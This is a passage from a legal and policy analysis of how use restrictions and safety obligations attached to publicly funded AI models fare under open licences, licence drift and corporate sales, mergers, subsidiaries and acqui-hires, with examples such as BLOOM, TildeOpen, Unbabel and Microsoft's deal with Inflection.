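In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020) proposed using licences to make conditions on behaviour legally enforceable. A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who distributes the model or a derivative to impose the same prohibitions. According to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, a guide by people who worked on that licence, distributors can otherwise choose their own terms. A company can therefore fine-tune such a model and keep the new weights secret, as long as its customers accept the same prohibitions.

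McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1 per cent had licences that limit use and 61.5 per cent had standard open-source licences. PEReN, a French government centre that works on digital regulation, prefers very open models whose licences rule out unethical use.

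A grant can't require both limits on use and a licence that meets the Open Source Initiative's usual definition of open source. Chae and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act generally exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A recipient that added use limits at the state's request might lose that exemption.

### BLOOM and its use restrictions

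BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights, exists because of a compute grant. BigScience Workshop's *BLOOM* (2024) recounts that BigScience, the open collaboration behind the model, started after the French agency GENCI awarded it time on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. According to BigScience, the organisers had applied for 5 million hours in February 2021, and SiliconANGLE (2022) quotes an estimated value of €3 million. The final training run took about three and a half months on 384 graphics processors and used 1.08 million GPU hours, roughly half of M's budget.

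BigScience released BLOOM under a RAIL dated May 2022. The licence defines derivatives to include models distilled from BLOOM's outputs, in nearly the same words Google used for Gemma in 2024. Under the text in ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience RAIL License v1.0*, hosting a model counts as distributing it. A software company that fine-tunes BLOOM and sells access to it through a website must therefore write the use limits into its customer contracts as an "enforceable provision". It must also tell customers about the limits, give them a copy of the licence, mark the files it changed and keep the existing notices. Another clause obliges it to require its users to comply.

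An attachment to the licence lists 13 forbidden uses of BLOOM. Some are crimes almost everywhere, such as exploiting children, but others are common in ordinary products, such as giving medical advice or publishing text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. The licence doesn't require anyone to test a derivative or report an incident. Its closest equivalent to a continuing safety duty is an obligation to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. BigScience also reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but this has little effect when someone runs the weights on a computer that BigScience can't reach.

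It is unclear who could enforce these terms. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's commentary on the general version of the licence, Mitchell (2023) asks who must be able to enforce the "enforceable provision". In Mitchell's example, BigScience publishes a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass people. Mitchell could not tell whether BigScience or a victim could sue the harasser, or whether the company that improved the model had to.

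The BigScience (2022) licence identifies the licensor only as "the participants of BigScience", a project for which more than 1,200 people registered. It doesn't name GENCI or the French state as a party. To enforce the licence, France would have to rely on the participation of its own public researchers or persuade another participant to act.

France doesn't seem to have demanded the use limits either, so they depended on the recipient being conscientious. *BLOOM* presents them as the project's own compromise between open access and responsible use, although the national research agency highlighted them in CNRS's *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*. Lucie-7B, a later model that a French company and a public laboratory trained on Jean Zay, has an unrestricted open licence, according to GENCI.

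A state could ask for a stronger licence for M, for example one that forbids anyone to distribute a modified M before running specified tests and publishing the results. This would work fairly well as a licence condition, since distribution is one of the acts that copyright controls (if copyright covers weights at all). A company that modified M and used it only internally would still not be bound by it.

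### TildeOpen and its permissive licence

Tilde, one of the four main winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge, used its 2 million GPU hours to train TildeOpen, a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages. According to LUMI and the model's page, *TildeOpen-30b*, Tilde released the model under CC BY 4.0, a permissive Creative Commons licence. This went beyond the challenge's requirements, which a research paper or a non-commercial licence would have met.

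CC BY requires people who share the model to give credit and note their changes, but it doesn't limit what the model is used for. The challenge's civil-use rule doesn't bind a defence contractor that downloads TildeOpen. Tilde can't add that restriction to the copies already published, because the licence is irrevocable. But a town council or a small translation business can adopt the model without hiring a lawyer, which is much of what the EU was paying for.

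*On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) discusses "M-licenses", which let the licensor add restrictions after release. They would suit a state that can't predict which of a model's abilities will prove dangerous. But businesses might hesitate to build on a model whose terms could tighten at any time, and the state would still have to find the people holding copies.

Creative Commons licences also fit models awkwardly. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a study of Kurdish speech models, points out that the licences were written for creative works and that no court has decided which changes to a model produce a derivative. That uncertainty hardly affects TildeOpen, whose CC BY licence permits derivatives, but it would matter a great deal if a grant relied on a Creative Commons licence that forbids derivatives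 or requires them to carry the same terms.

### How often licence terms survive

Licence drift is the loss or replacement of licence terms as people copy a model, modify it and build it into software. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, measured this drift from models on Hugging Face to applications on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They took 9,112 popular models, searched GitHub for Python files that mentioned them, and analysed the code to check that it ran the model. They compared each model's licence category with the licences in the application's repository, the folder for its code and documents.

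Only 0.4 per cent of repositories kept the model's licence when it was a machine-learning licence, a category that includes RAILs and Meta's Llama licences. When it was a copyleft licence, 25.3 per cent kept it. Under the researchers' rules, 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application violated the model's licence.

*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed 232,270 chains from a training dataset through a model to an application. At the step from model to application, 4.2 per cent of machine-learning licences and 39.0 per cent of copyleft licences survived. Of the 321 downstream applications of StarCoder, a code-writing model under a RAIL, that had a known licence, 314 had dropped the RAIL's terms.

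The tenfold difference for machine-learning licences probably comes from the samples, not from better behaviour. The 2026 survival figures cover only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face. They also exclude any chain in which the dataset, the model or the application lacked a recognised licence. Developers who document their data may attract users who are more careful about licences. The figures also count chains, so an application whose model lists 20 datasets can appear 20 times, which gives a few well-documented models a lot of weight.

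The exact percentages are therefore less informative than the ranking, which is the same in both studies. Copyleft survives far more often than limits on behaviour. Jewitt and colleagues point to the software tools developed over decades to support copyleft, and limits on behaviour have no comparable tools.

Neither survival figure measures lawbreaking directly. An application's repository often contains no weights, only a line of code that downloads them from Hugging Face, and its developer can reasonably put an MIT licence on the code. A RAIL also lets a derivative carry different terms if they repeat the use limits. The violation rate depends heavily on the rules researchers apply. When Jewitt and colleagues used the rules behind the EU's licensing tool instead of their own, the rate fell from 35.5 to 3.2 per cent. The lower figure is too low for this purpose because the EU's rules don't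 account for the use limits in machine-learning licences. Even where an application's developer has broken no rule, the next developer sees an MIT label and no sign of the limits.

Licences last better when someone makes one model from another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected data on 1.86 million models and examined 320,065 links between a parent model and its derivative. The licence changed in 14.98 per cent of them. If every step carried the same independent risk, the share of models that still had the original licence after five steps would be

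0.85⁵ ≈ 0.44.

Restrictive licences may fare worse than this average, because most licences on Hugging Face are permissive and the changes were mainly from restrictive terms to looser ones. Developers who replaced Gemma's licence most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains Gemma's use limits. A derivative's model card is also roughly half as long as its parent's, so a safety warning could disappear even where the licence remains.

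Even credit is often lost. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited models labelled with the MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD licence and found that only 3.2 per cent included both the full licence text and a copyright notice. Of the applications that used those models, 5.75 per cent preserved the model's notice. The audit didn't cover CC BY, but a funder that hopes finished products will acknowledge its supercomputer will probably be disappointed.

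### Whether a lost label matters

Deleting a licence doesn't end its terms. Someone who uploads a copy of BLOOM under an MIT label cannot grant MIT rights, so downloaders gain no rights from the label. Courts outside the United States enforce licence terms too. In 2023 a court in Milan held that a company had lost its permission by breaking the terms of a BSD licence, so its commercial distribution was an infringement.

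This argument is weaker for models because it assumes that copyright protects weights, which is doubtful. Without copyright, a RAIL can bind people only as a contract, so the label matters more. Someone who found BLOOM under an MIT label never agreed to BigScience's terms. Chae and colleagues note that US courts are generally sceptical even of terms that a website only links to, unless the user had notice of them.

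There is also little sign that anyone enforces use limits on models. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the clauses had not been "tested in court" and that tools for tracking compliance were "severely lacking". A scanner can find a model's name in public code, but it can't show that a company uses the model privately for a forbidden purpose. The RAIL Initiative leaves enforcement to each licensor's discretion and argues that the possibility of a lawsuit is enough to deter misuse. This is much more plausible for a large company whose lawyers read licences than for an anonymous fraudster, and nobody can count the misuses that such companies decided against. If the state wants M's licence to deter misuse, it needs its own right to sue and an office funded to do so.

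Licensors can also drop the limits, since a public licence binds the people who accept it and not the developer that grants it. DeepSeek put use limits on its V3 model but released its later R1 model under the MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI first published its Dolma dataset under an ImpACT licence. That family of licences forbids derivatives for high-risk uses, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024). The institute later switched Dolma to a more permissive licence. Developer A could likewise publish M again without limits, unless the compute-grant agreement prohibited this.

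### Gates, signatures and delays

Jewitt and colleagues advise rights holders to back up the licence with contractual terms or gated access if they need compliance. The least restrictive form of gating requires users to log in and accept the terms before they download. This supplies the agreement that a bare licence may lack, along with a list of account names. Users lose their anonymity, but access otherwise stays almost as open. However, the terms bind only the people who accept them, and one of those people can upload a copy somewhere else. Chae and colleagues would add sanctions by hosting platforms, which can remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse but have no power over copies already downloaded.

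A stricter rule would release the weights only to approved applicants. Meta tried this with its first Llama model in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly. Requiring approval also restricts access more, because hobbyists and small firms may give up, and whoever reviews applications can refuse people for bad reasons. Developer A would have a reason to turn away competitors, so the state should set the criteria or hear appeals.

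Ordinary signed contracts can bind recipients of M more effectively than a licence, and they don't depend on copyright. Each recipient could promise the state directly that it will test modified versions, report incidents and pass the weights only to others who sign. However, the state would have to negotiate with and supervise every holder, and nobody could freely republish M. This may be a sensible way to share a dangerous model with 50 laboratories, but it isn't open release, so it wouldn't fulfil a grant that promised the public an open model.

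In a staged release, the developer still intends to publish the full weights, but later. OpenAI published the smallest version of GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full model that November, after watching for misuse in between. Developer A could offer M through its own website for six months, keep the usage logs, and publish the weights only if no serious problem appeared. The delay places no obligations on anyone after publication, but it lets the state learn how M behaves while it can still stop the release. However, M might be out of date by the time the public received it. Someone could also buy Developer A during those six months, before it had published anything.

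## Mergers, share sales and asset sales

A buyer that wants M can buy Developer A's shares, merge with Developer A, or buy M without the company. The same engineers may end up working on M in all three cases. But if the compute-grant agreement doesn't mention sales, ordinary company and contract law determines what the buyer owes the state, and those obligations differ from case to case.

Suppose a foreign company, B, wants to acquire M two years after the award. Developer A must still report incidents for three more years. It has also promised to test M before each release and not to transfer the weights abroad without consent.

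### Share sales

In a share sale, B buys the shares from Developer A's shareholders. Developer A keeps its contracts and weights and is still bound by all three promises to the state, but B isn't bound by them. The House of Lords held in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897) that a company is a separate legal person even from someone who owns nearly all its shares. In *United States v Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court treated it as a general principle that a parent company isn't liable for its subsidiary's acts merely because it controls the subsidiary. EU countries start from the same rule.

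However, B now decides whether Developer A has the staff and money to keep its promises. B could hire Developer A's engineers, take a licence to M and run it on its own servers. Developer A could then report only the incidents that B chose to pass on, and if B released a new version, Developer A could argue that the release wasn't its own. Copying the weights to B's servers abroad would break the third promise, but the state would have to sue Developer A, which by then might own very little.

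Courts occasionally look past a company to its owner, but that is unlikely to help the state here. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption limited this power in English law to cases where someone uses a company they control to evade an existing duty. B had no duty to the state before it bought the shares. A claim that B induced Developer A to break its contract might also fail, at least in the United States. In 1995 a federal appeals court applying Connecticut law held that a parent commits no wrong by directing its wholly owned subsidiary to break a contract that no longer serves the subsidiary's interests.

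The state keeps some practical influence if Developer A wants more computing time, but the sale can weaken that too. The EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise counts a majority owner's staff and turnover, so a start-up owned by a large corporation no longer qualifies for programmes reserved for small firms.

### Why anti-assignment clauses miss share sales

Public agreements often forbid the recipient to assign the agreement (transfer its rights under it to someone else) without the state's consent. Such a clause doesn't let the state veto a takeover by share sale, because Developer A remains the party to the agreement and has assigned nothing.

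Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, applies this rule even when the buyer shuts down the acquired company's business. Roche bought the diagnostics company BioVeris in 2007 through a merger in which BioVeris survived as a subsidiary, then laid off BioVeris's staff and closed its operations. Meso Scale, another diagnostics company, had a contract that forbade assignment without its consent, including assignment by operation of law. In *Meso Scale v Roche* (2013), the Delaware Court of Chancery found that no assignment had taken place.

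A federal court in California had reached the opposite result in *SQL Solutions v Oracle* (1991), where it treated a similar takeover as the transfer of a software licence. The licence covered another company's copyright, and federal law lets copyright owners choose whom they license. If a state owned the copyright in M and licensed it to Developer A, it might therefore be able to argue that a takeover of Developer A transferred the licence, an argument it wouldn't have under an ordinary compute grant.

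The Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government purchasing rather than grants, has long treated asset sales and share sales differently. A contractor that sells the assets it uses for a contract needs the government to sign a novation, an agreement that replaces one party with another. A share sale normally needs no novation, as long as the contractor keeps control of the assets and does the work.

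An anti-assignment clause also does not cover a sale of M by itself. The clause restricts transfers of the agreement, and a buyer that wants the model without the duties does not want to take over the agreement. The state would welcome an assignment of the duties to that buyer, but the clause does not require it. Covering share sales requires a different term, triggered by a change of control.

### Mergers

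In a merger in the strict sense, two companies become one. If Developer A merges into company B, A ceases to exist, and B acquires its property and duties without signing anything with the state. Delaware's corporation statute attaches all the debts, liabilities and duties of the merging companies to the survivor. The EU's 2017 company law directive also passes all assets and liabilities to the acquiring company, which European lawyers call universal succession.

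This is the best outcome for the state. B now has the model, the usage logs and the engineers, and it owes the tests and reports itself. Its duties still cover only M, so B's other models stay outside the agreement. The promise about transfers abroad is harder to apply, because a foreign company now owns the weights even though the file may still be on the same server. The state might also have to sue B in a foreign court.

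An anti-assignment clause can cover this kind of merger in the United States, particularly if it mentions transfers by operation of law, because the party to the agreement changes. Buyers can avoid triggering the clause with a reverse triangular merger, the form that Roche used. B creates a new subsidiary that merges into Developer A, and Developer A survives as a company owned by B. Developer A still holds all the duties, but the state is in the same position as after a share sale.

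Britain has no everyday equivalent of the American merger, and when the press reports a merger of two British companies, it is usually a share sale. Under the Companies Act 2006, companies can ask a court to approve a scheme that transfers one company's property and liabilities, including duties, to another, but the transfer may not include everything. In *Nokes v Doncaster Amalgamated Collieries* (1940), the House of Lords held under an earlier version of this power that a miner's employment contract had not passed to the new company, because workers may choose whom they work for. B might argue that a grant awarded to a particular team is personal in the same way. The EU's rules on cross-border mergers stopped covering British companies after Brexit.

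### Asset sales

If B buys M for cash, Developer A keeps the agreement and B gets the weights. The general American rule is that someone who buys a company's assets doesn't take on its liabilities. The California Supreme Court listed four exceptions in *Ray v Alad* (1977):

- The buyer agreed to take on the liability, either expressly or by its conduct. If B went on using the rest of Developer A's cluster time, a court might infer that it had accepted the duties along with the benefit.
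- The sale was a merger in all but name, known as a de facto merger.
- The buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, with largely the same people behind a new company.
- The parties made the sale fraudulently, to escape the seller's obligations.

An ordinary cash purchase by B would probably fit none of these. Courts deciding whether a sale was a de facto merger look at whether the seller's owners became owners of the buyer, whether the same managers carried on the same business, whether the seller soon dissolved, and whether the buyer paid the debts that had to be paid to keep the business running. In *Cargo Partner v Albatrans* (2003), a federal appeals court applying New York law refused to find a de facto merger where the seller's owners had not become owners of the buyer. Developer A's founders could therefore sell M for cash and go to work for B without making B liable. The state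 would have a much better case if B paid in its own shares and Developer A then dissolved.

Even then, the remedy is uncertain. These exceptions developed mainly for people who were owed money, such as unpaid suppliers and injured customers. A court might hesitate to order three years of safety tests from a company that never signed the agreement.

English law has no doctrine of de facto merger or mere continuation, so the buyer owes the state nothing unless it signs a novation or makes some other promise. Section 423 of the Insolvency Act 1986 lets a court reverse a sale at too low a price if the seller's purpose was to put assets beyond the reach of someone with a claim. A buyer that pays a fair price is therefore unlikely to have its purchase reversed under that section.

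EU countries have no common rule, and some are stricter with a buyer that takes over a whole business. Under Germany's commercial code, a buyer that carries on a business under its old name is liable for the debts the previous owner incurred in running it, unless the buyer registers an exclusion or tells the creditor about one. In Italy, the buyer of a business takes over its contracts, except personal ones, unless buyer and seller agree otherwise. Domyn, which leads the EUROPA consortium, is Italian, so that rule might apply to a sale of its business. It probably would not apply to a sale of the weights alone, because a single file is not a business.

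Employment contracts, by contrast, pass automatically to the buyer of a business in both the EU and Britain. B could therefore have to keep employing the engineer who ran Developer A's safety tests, even if it did not have to continue the tests.

### AMD and Silo AI

Silo AI, a Helsinki company, built the Poro and Viking language models with university partners on the public LUMI supercomputer. In July 2024, AMD (2024) announced an agreement to buy Silo AI for about $665 million in cash. AMD already knew the work well because LUMI runs on more than 12,000 of its processors. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the purchase gave AMD about 300 AI experts, and Silo AI co-founder Peter Sarlin would continue to lead them.

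AMD didn't state the legal form of the purchase. Its announcement describes buying the company rather than a list of assets, which suggests a share sale. If so, Silo AI kept any obligations it still had from its projects on LUMI, and AMD took on none of them directly.

This seems to have mattered little for Poro and Viking. AMD's announcement already described both as open source, and a change of owner doesn't withdraw published weights. The announcement mentions no continuing duties from the LUMI projects, so there is no public sign that the sale left any unmet.

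The Finnish state kept funding the company under its new owner. In May 2025, Business Finland (2025), the national innovation funding agency, awarded AMD Silo AI €15 million towards a five-year programme whose participants get dedicated access to LUMI. That month, OpenEuroLLM (2025), a European project co-led by Sarlin to build open language models, won 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI.

After a share sale, the state can use a new award to bind the new parent, by requiring it to sign alongside the subsidiary. Business Finland did not say in its announcement whether AMD itself promised anything. The state gets this chance only if the company wants more public money, which a subsidiary of a large chipmaker may not need.

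### TransPerfect and Unbabel

There are conflicting accounts of the Unbabel sale. On 22 August 2025, TransPerfect (2025), a translation company based in New York, announced that it had acquired Unbabel. Unbabel's chief executive, Vasco Pedro, called it a "total acquisition" in ECO News' *US company TransPerfect acquires Unbabel*. But TransPerfect's law firm, Baker Botts, described a purchase of "key assets", namely Unbabel's AI platform, language models, customer relationships and selected employees.

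Later events fit the lawyers' description better. Lusa's *Unbabel creditors approve closure, liquidation* (2026) reported that the assets had belonged to Unbabel Inc., the parent of the Portuguese company called Unbabel. The Portuguese company was not part of the sale, and it had no business or employees left when its creditors approved its liquidation in July 2026.

There are also two Unbabel companies, a parent and a subsidiary. Public descriptions of the Large AI Grand Challenge name the winner as Unbabel of Portugal but don't identify which company signed for the computing time or which owned the resulting models. If the subsidiary signed and the parent owned the models, the company that sold them was never a party to the agreement. A state can avoid this by having every group company that will own the weights sign too.

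Unbabel had released Tower+, a family of translation models with up to 72 billion parameters, with open weights in June 2025, according to Slator's *From AI Translation to AI Localization With Unbabel’s Open-Weight Tower+*. Anyone with a copy could keep using it after the sale. The paper *Tower+* (2025) acknowledges two grants of computing time from EuroHPC. TransPerfect said it would build TowerLLM, Unbabel's flagship commercial model, into its own products, and nothing in the public record suggests that any grant condition prevented this.

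EuroLLM, a project Unbabel shared with universities and other companies, also continued after the sale. *Open & Multilingual LLMs for Europe*, a presentation for Unbabel (Martins, 2025), put its computing time at 1.68 million GPU hours on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona. The partners released the largest model in February 2026, along with its multilingual web training data and its code. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) lists TransPerfect among its authors' employers and notes that some authors did the work while at Unbabel. The universities had their own part in the project and reasons to publish, so the release didn't depend on the buyer alone. This is a reason to award large grants to several recipients, each of which holds the weights and is obliged to make the release.

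The outcome of the Grand Challenge award is harder to trace. Unbabel received €250,000 in addition to the 2 million GPU hours, according to EuroCC, a European supercomputing network. Unbabel was to use the award to train a model called TowerMoE on Leonardo, and Martins's March 2025 presentation listed the model as "coming soon". Unbabel doesn't appear to have released it, and TransPerfect's announcement doesn't mention it. There is no public account of how many of the hours Unbabel used.

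This is not evidence of a breach. A published paper would have been enough, and the winners had until after the 12-month computing period to produce one, according to LUMI. The organisers gave out the awards in June 2024, so that period would have ended close to the sale or after it. The Grand Challenge is therefore a real example of the risk to one-off duties that fall due late, although nobody has shown that Unbabel failed to perform one. Martins recommended that the EU's AI Factories "encourage / require" open models, data and code.

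The Tower-v3 allocation had more than eight months left when TransPerfect announced the purchase. According to EuroHPC JU's *Tower-v3*, the allocation provided 32,000 node hours on MareNostrum 5 between May 2025 and May 2026, to develop models of between 2 and 70 billion parameters. Each node in that part of the machine has four GPUs, so this was about 128,000 GPU hours, or 6 per cent of the GPU time used to train M. EuroHPC JU's page contains no mention of the sale, no information on who used the remaining time, and no commitment to a release.

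Some facts would point towards a de facto merger under the American tests. Pedro expected most of the staff to move to TransPerfect and the brand to continue, at least at first, and he stayed on to oversee the transition. But ECO News' *Unbabel investor challenges sale of start-up to TransPerfect* (2026) reported that many investors lost everything, so Unbabel's old owners don't seem to have become owners of TransPerfect. That would probably rule out a de facto merger under the New York rule, although another country's law might govern the agreements.

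Portugal has a remedy closer to the fraud exception, the *pauliana* action, which lets creditors challenge a debtor's transactions that harm them. The investment fund Buenavista brought one for €12.75 million in December 2025. Even a successful claim mainly lets the creditor recover what it is owed from the assets in the buyer's hands. It would not make the buyer perform a continuing duty such as incident reporting. ECO News also reported that Unbabel's senior secured lender played a key role in the sale, which suggests that a start-up's lenders may have more say than the state over who gets its models.

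Portugal's recovery plan had also given Unbabel €14.1 million for an AI project. Unbabel's four parts of the project were still under way around the time of the sale, according to Essential Business' *Investment agency probes Unbabel over €13.3 million funding*, and Sword Health, another consortium member, took over as leader. Lusa reported in 2026 that Unbabel had met all its commitments under the plan but had to return about €1.3 million because its certified spending had fallen short. The funding agency is listed as a creditor of the company left behind after the sale. None of the reports suggests that TransPerfect owes the money, which is consistent with the default rule for asset sales.

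### Cohere and Aleph Alpha

Another sale was pending in the autumn of 2026. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported in April that the Canadian developer Cohere had agreed to buy Germany's Aleph Alpha, and quoted Cohere's finance chief: "we are going to merge the two entities". Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026) called it a plan to "join forces". According to Riehl's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), the companies signed a business combination agreement in September and expected to complete the deal later in the year, subject to regulatory approval.

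It is unclear from these descriptions whether Aleph Alpha will survive as a separate company. The EU's cross-border merger rules don't apply to Canadian companies, so a purchase or exchange of shares is more likely than a direct merger. Aleph Alpha, but not Cohere, would then be bound by Aleph Alpha's existing agreements with public bodies. Aleph Alpha was a partner in OpenGPT-X, a publicly funded project that trained an open language model on a supercomputer in Jülich, but the announcements don't cover obligations from that or any other grant.

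The German government may have more influence as a buyer of the company's services. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* describes the government as an anchor customer, and a customer can demand new terms from whoever owns the supplier. Cohere (2026) has advertised "governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", but the state could rely on those only if Cohere put them into a contract or accepted them as a condition of approval.

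### What foreign-investment review can do

Many governments can stop or restrict a takeover on security grounds. In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment reviews foreign purchases of American businesses, and the president can block them. EU member states make their own decisions, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes Germany's system as one of the most established and active in Europe.

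Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 is unusually broad. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company that does certain kinds of AI work, and ministers can also examine sales of assets, including know-how. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensor technology to a company in Beijing. Ministers could therefore examine B's purchase of M as well as its purchase of Developer A.

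A review can even create a duty that the grant did not. If the government approved the sale on condition that B kept the weights in the country, B itself would owe that duty and could face penalties for breaking it. That condition could replace Developer A's third promise with a firmer one.

However, the reviewers judge whether a purchase threatens security, not whether the buyer will honour a compute grant. They might approve B without conditions because it comes from an allied country, and whether the incident reports continue would then depend on the original agreement. They are even less likely to hold a buyer to a promise of open release, since they have little reason to make it publish a powerful model and may prefer that it doesn't. American and German reviews also don't cover domestic buyers, who can abandon the grant's obligations just as easily as foreign ones.

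Once B has its approval and complies with any conditions, the reviewers cannot make it perform Developer A's other promises, so the agency that awarded the compute has to rely on its own contract. B might also avoid a compulsory notification by hiring Developer A's engineers and taking a licence to M instead of buying the company.

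## Restructuring without an ordinary sale

Hiring Developer A's engineers and licensing M is one of several ways to separate a model from its obligations without buying the model or the company. A corporate group can also let a weak subsidiary sign the compute-grant agreement, change its corporate form, or go through insolvency. Companies usually do these things for ordinary business reasons, but the state may still lose its safety tests and incident reports.

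### A subsidiary that signs for its group

Suppose Developer A sets up a subsidiary, A Compute, with $10,000, and A Compute signs the compute-grant agreement. Developer A lends it engineers, who train M on the state's cluster. A Compute then gives Developer A a permanent, exclusive licence to M for a token fee. Developer A builds M into its products and collects the revenue, while A Compute is bound by all three promises to the state.

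If the tests stop, the state can sue A Compute, which has no staff to run them and almost no money to pay damages. A Compute still owns M, but nobody would pay much for M because of the exclusive licence. Limited liability protects Developer A, because shareholders normally risk only the money they put into a company. This rule lets people invest in uncertain projects without risking everything else they own.

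American courts sometimes hold a company's owner liable for the company's obligations, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. In New York, the claimant must show that the owner completely dominated the company in the transaction at issue and used that power to commit a fraud or wrong against the claimant. Thin funding alone doesn't meet this test. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs tried to hold the owner personally liable, but New York's highest court rejected the claim as pleaded.

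*Kinney Shoe v Polan* (1991) reached the opposite result on facts closer to those of A Compute. Lincoln Polan rented a building through a company that had no money, elected no officers and kept no minutes, and that company sublet part of the building to another of his companies. A federal appeals court applying West Virginia law held Polan personally liable for the rent. Developer A could avoid that result fairly cheaply by giving A Compute a working board, separate accounts and a plausible licence fee. The court also recognised that a lender able to investigate a company's finances may have to accept the risks an investigation would have revealed. An agency that awards $5 million of computing time is in much the same position.

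English courts are stricter still. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), the Court of Appeal accepted that a group may arrange its affairs so that future liabilities fall on one company rather than another. A Compute fits this description because Developer A owed the state nothing when it created the subsidiary.

The state might do better by challenging the licence. Most US states let creditors undo a transfer if the company received too little for it and was left without reasonable means to carry on. A court could cancel the token-fee licence or make Developer A pay what the licence is really worth, which would give A Compute assets the state could claim. But a fair licence fee would defeat this claim, and Developer A still wouldn't have promised to test anything. The state can avoid the problem by asking for a parent guarantee before it makes the award.

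Groups have good reasons to use subsidiaries. Outside investors may want a share in one project but not the whole company, and putting each project in its own subsidiary keeps one failure from bankrupting the others. Funders also encourage the practice, because many require a recipient established in their own territory, and a state with this rule may end up funding a local subsidiary that has few assets.

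### Microsoft and Inflection

In a licence-and-hire deal, often called an acqui-hire, a larger firm hires a start-up's staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Inflection, an American start-up founded in 2022, had built its own language models and a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of its team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. The arrangement had five parts, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority:

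- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's employees.
- Inflection gave Microsoft a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property.
- Inflection and its shareholders accepted payment to waive any claims against Microsoft over the hiring.
- Microsoft enlarged an existing line of credit to Inflection and loosened the restrictions on its use.
- Microsoft agreed to lend some of the hired engineers back to Inflection for a transition period.

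ITPro's *Microsoft swerves anti-trust probe over Inflection AI ‘arrangements’* put the reported value of the arrangement at about $650 million. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for all of Inflection because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had struggled to gain users. Inflection appointed a new chief executive, turned to business customers, and offered its latest model to other companies. These are believable commercial reasons, and nothing suggests that either company was trying to escape a public obligation.

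If company B made the same deal with Developer A, Developer A would still owe the state everything it had promised. But it would have lost the people who knew how to test M, leaving the same gaps in testing and reporting as a share sale would. The state could sue Developer A for failing to run required tests on its own releases, but it could sue B only for knowingly causing a breach, for example by having Developer A send the weights abroad. A waiver like Inflection's would not protect B from that claim, because Developer A and its shareholders can't waive the state's rights.

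The agreement to lend engineers back is the part of the Inflection deal that would help the state most. If B lent back enough of Developer A's former staff for three years, Developer A could keep running the tests.

### What the competition authorities decided

In September 2024 the CMA found that the Inflection deal created a "relevant merger situation", which gave it the power to review the deal. The test under British law is whether two enterprises have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities rather than a separate legal entity. The hired team and the licence together let Microsoft continue Inflection's plans for consumer products. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even without other assets. It then cleared the deal because Pi was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

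According to the German law firm Noerr, Microsoft had argued that no employees were transferred because they had chosen to move. This did not persuade the CMA or regulators elsewhere. The European Commission regarded the deal as a concentration, the EU's term for a merger, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2024). But the EU's Court of Justice ruled in another case, *Illumina/Grail*, that national authorities cannot refer a deal to the Commission if they lack the power to review it themselves. All seven countries that had referred the Inflection deal withdrew their requests, and the Commission made no decision. The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that the deal fell below its thresholds.

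Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, called the deal a de facto takeover in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). The price exceeded the German threshold of €400 million, but Pi had too few German users for the authority to have jurisdiction. The UK, EU and German regulators all saw something like a merger, but only the UK regulator completed a review. If a compute-grant agreement transferred its obligations to the other company whenever competition law recognised a merger, the parties would probably argue about which country's law counted and whether a regulator had to have jurisdiction.

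A looser partnership may not count as a merger. In March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, as it then stood, was not a relevant merger situation, because Microsoft influenced OpenAI but had not gained control of it in practice.

Even a clear finding wouldn't bind B to Developer A's obligations. The CMA's finding concerned its own power to protect competition and didn't make Microsoft a party to Inflection's contracts. A "de facto takeover" in German competition law also doesn't amount to a de facto merger under the American asset-sale rules, because the start-up in a licence-and-hire deal normally continues to exist with its old shareholders.

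### Nvidia's deals with Groq and Poolside

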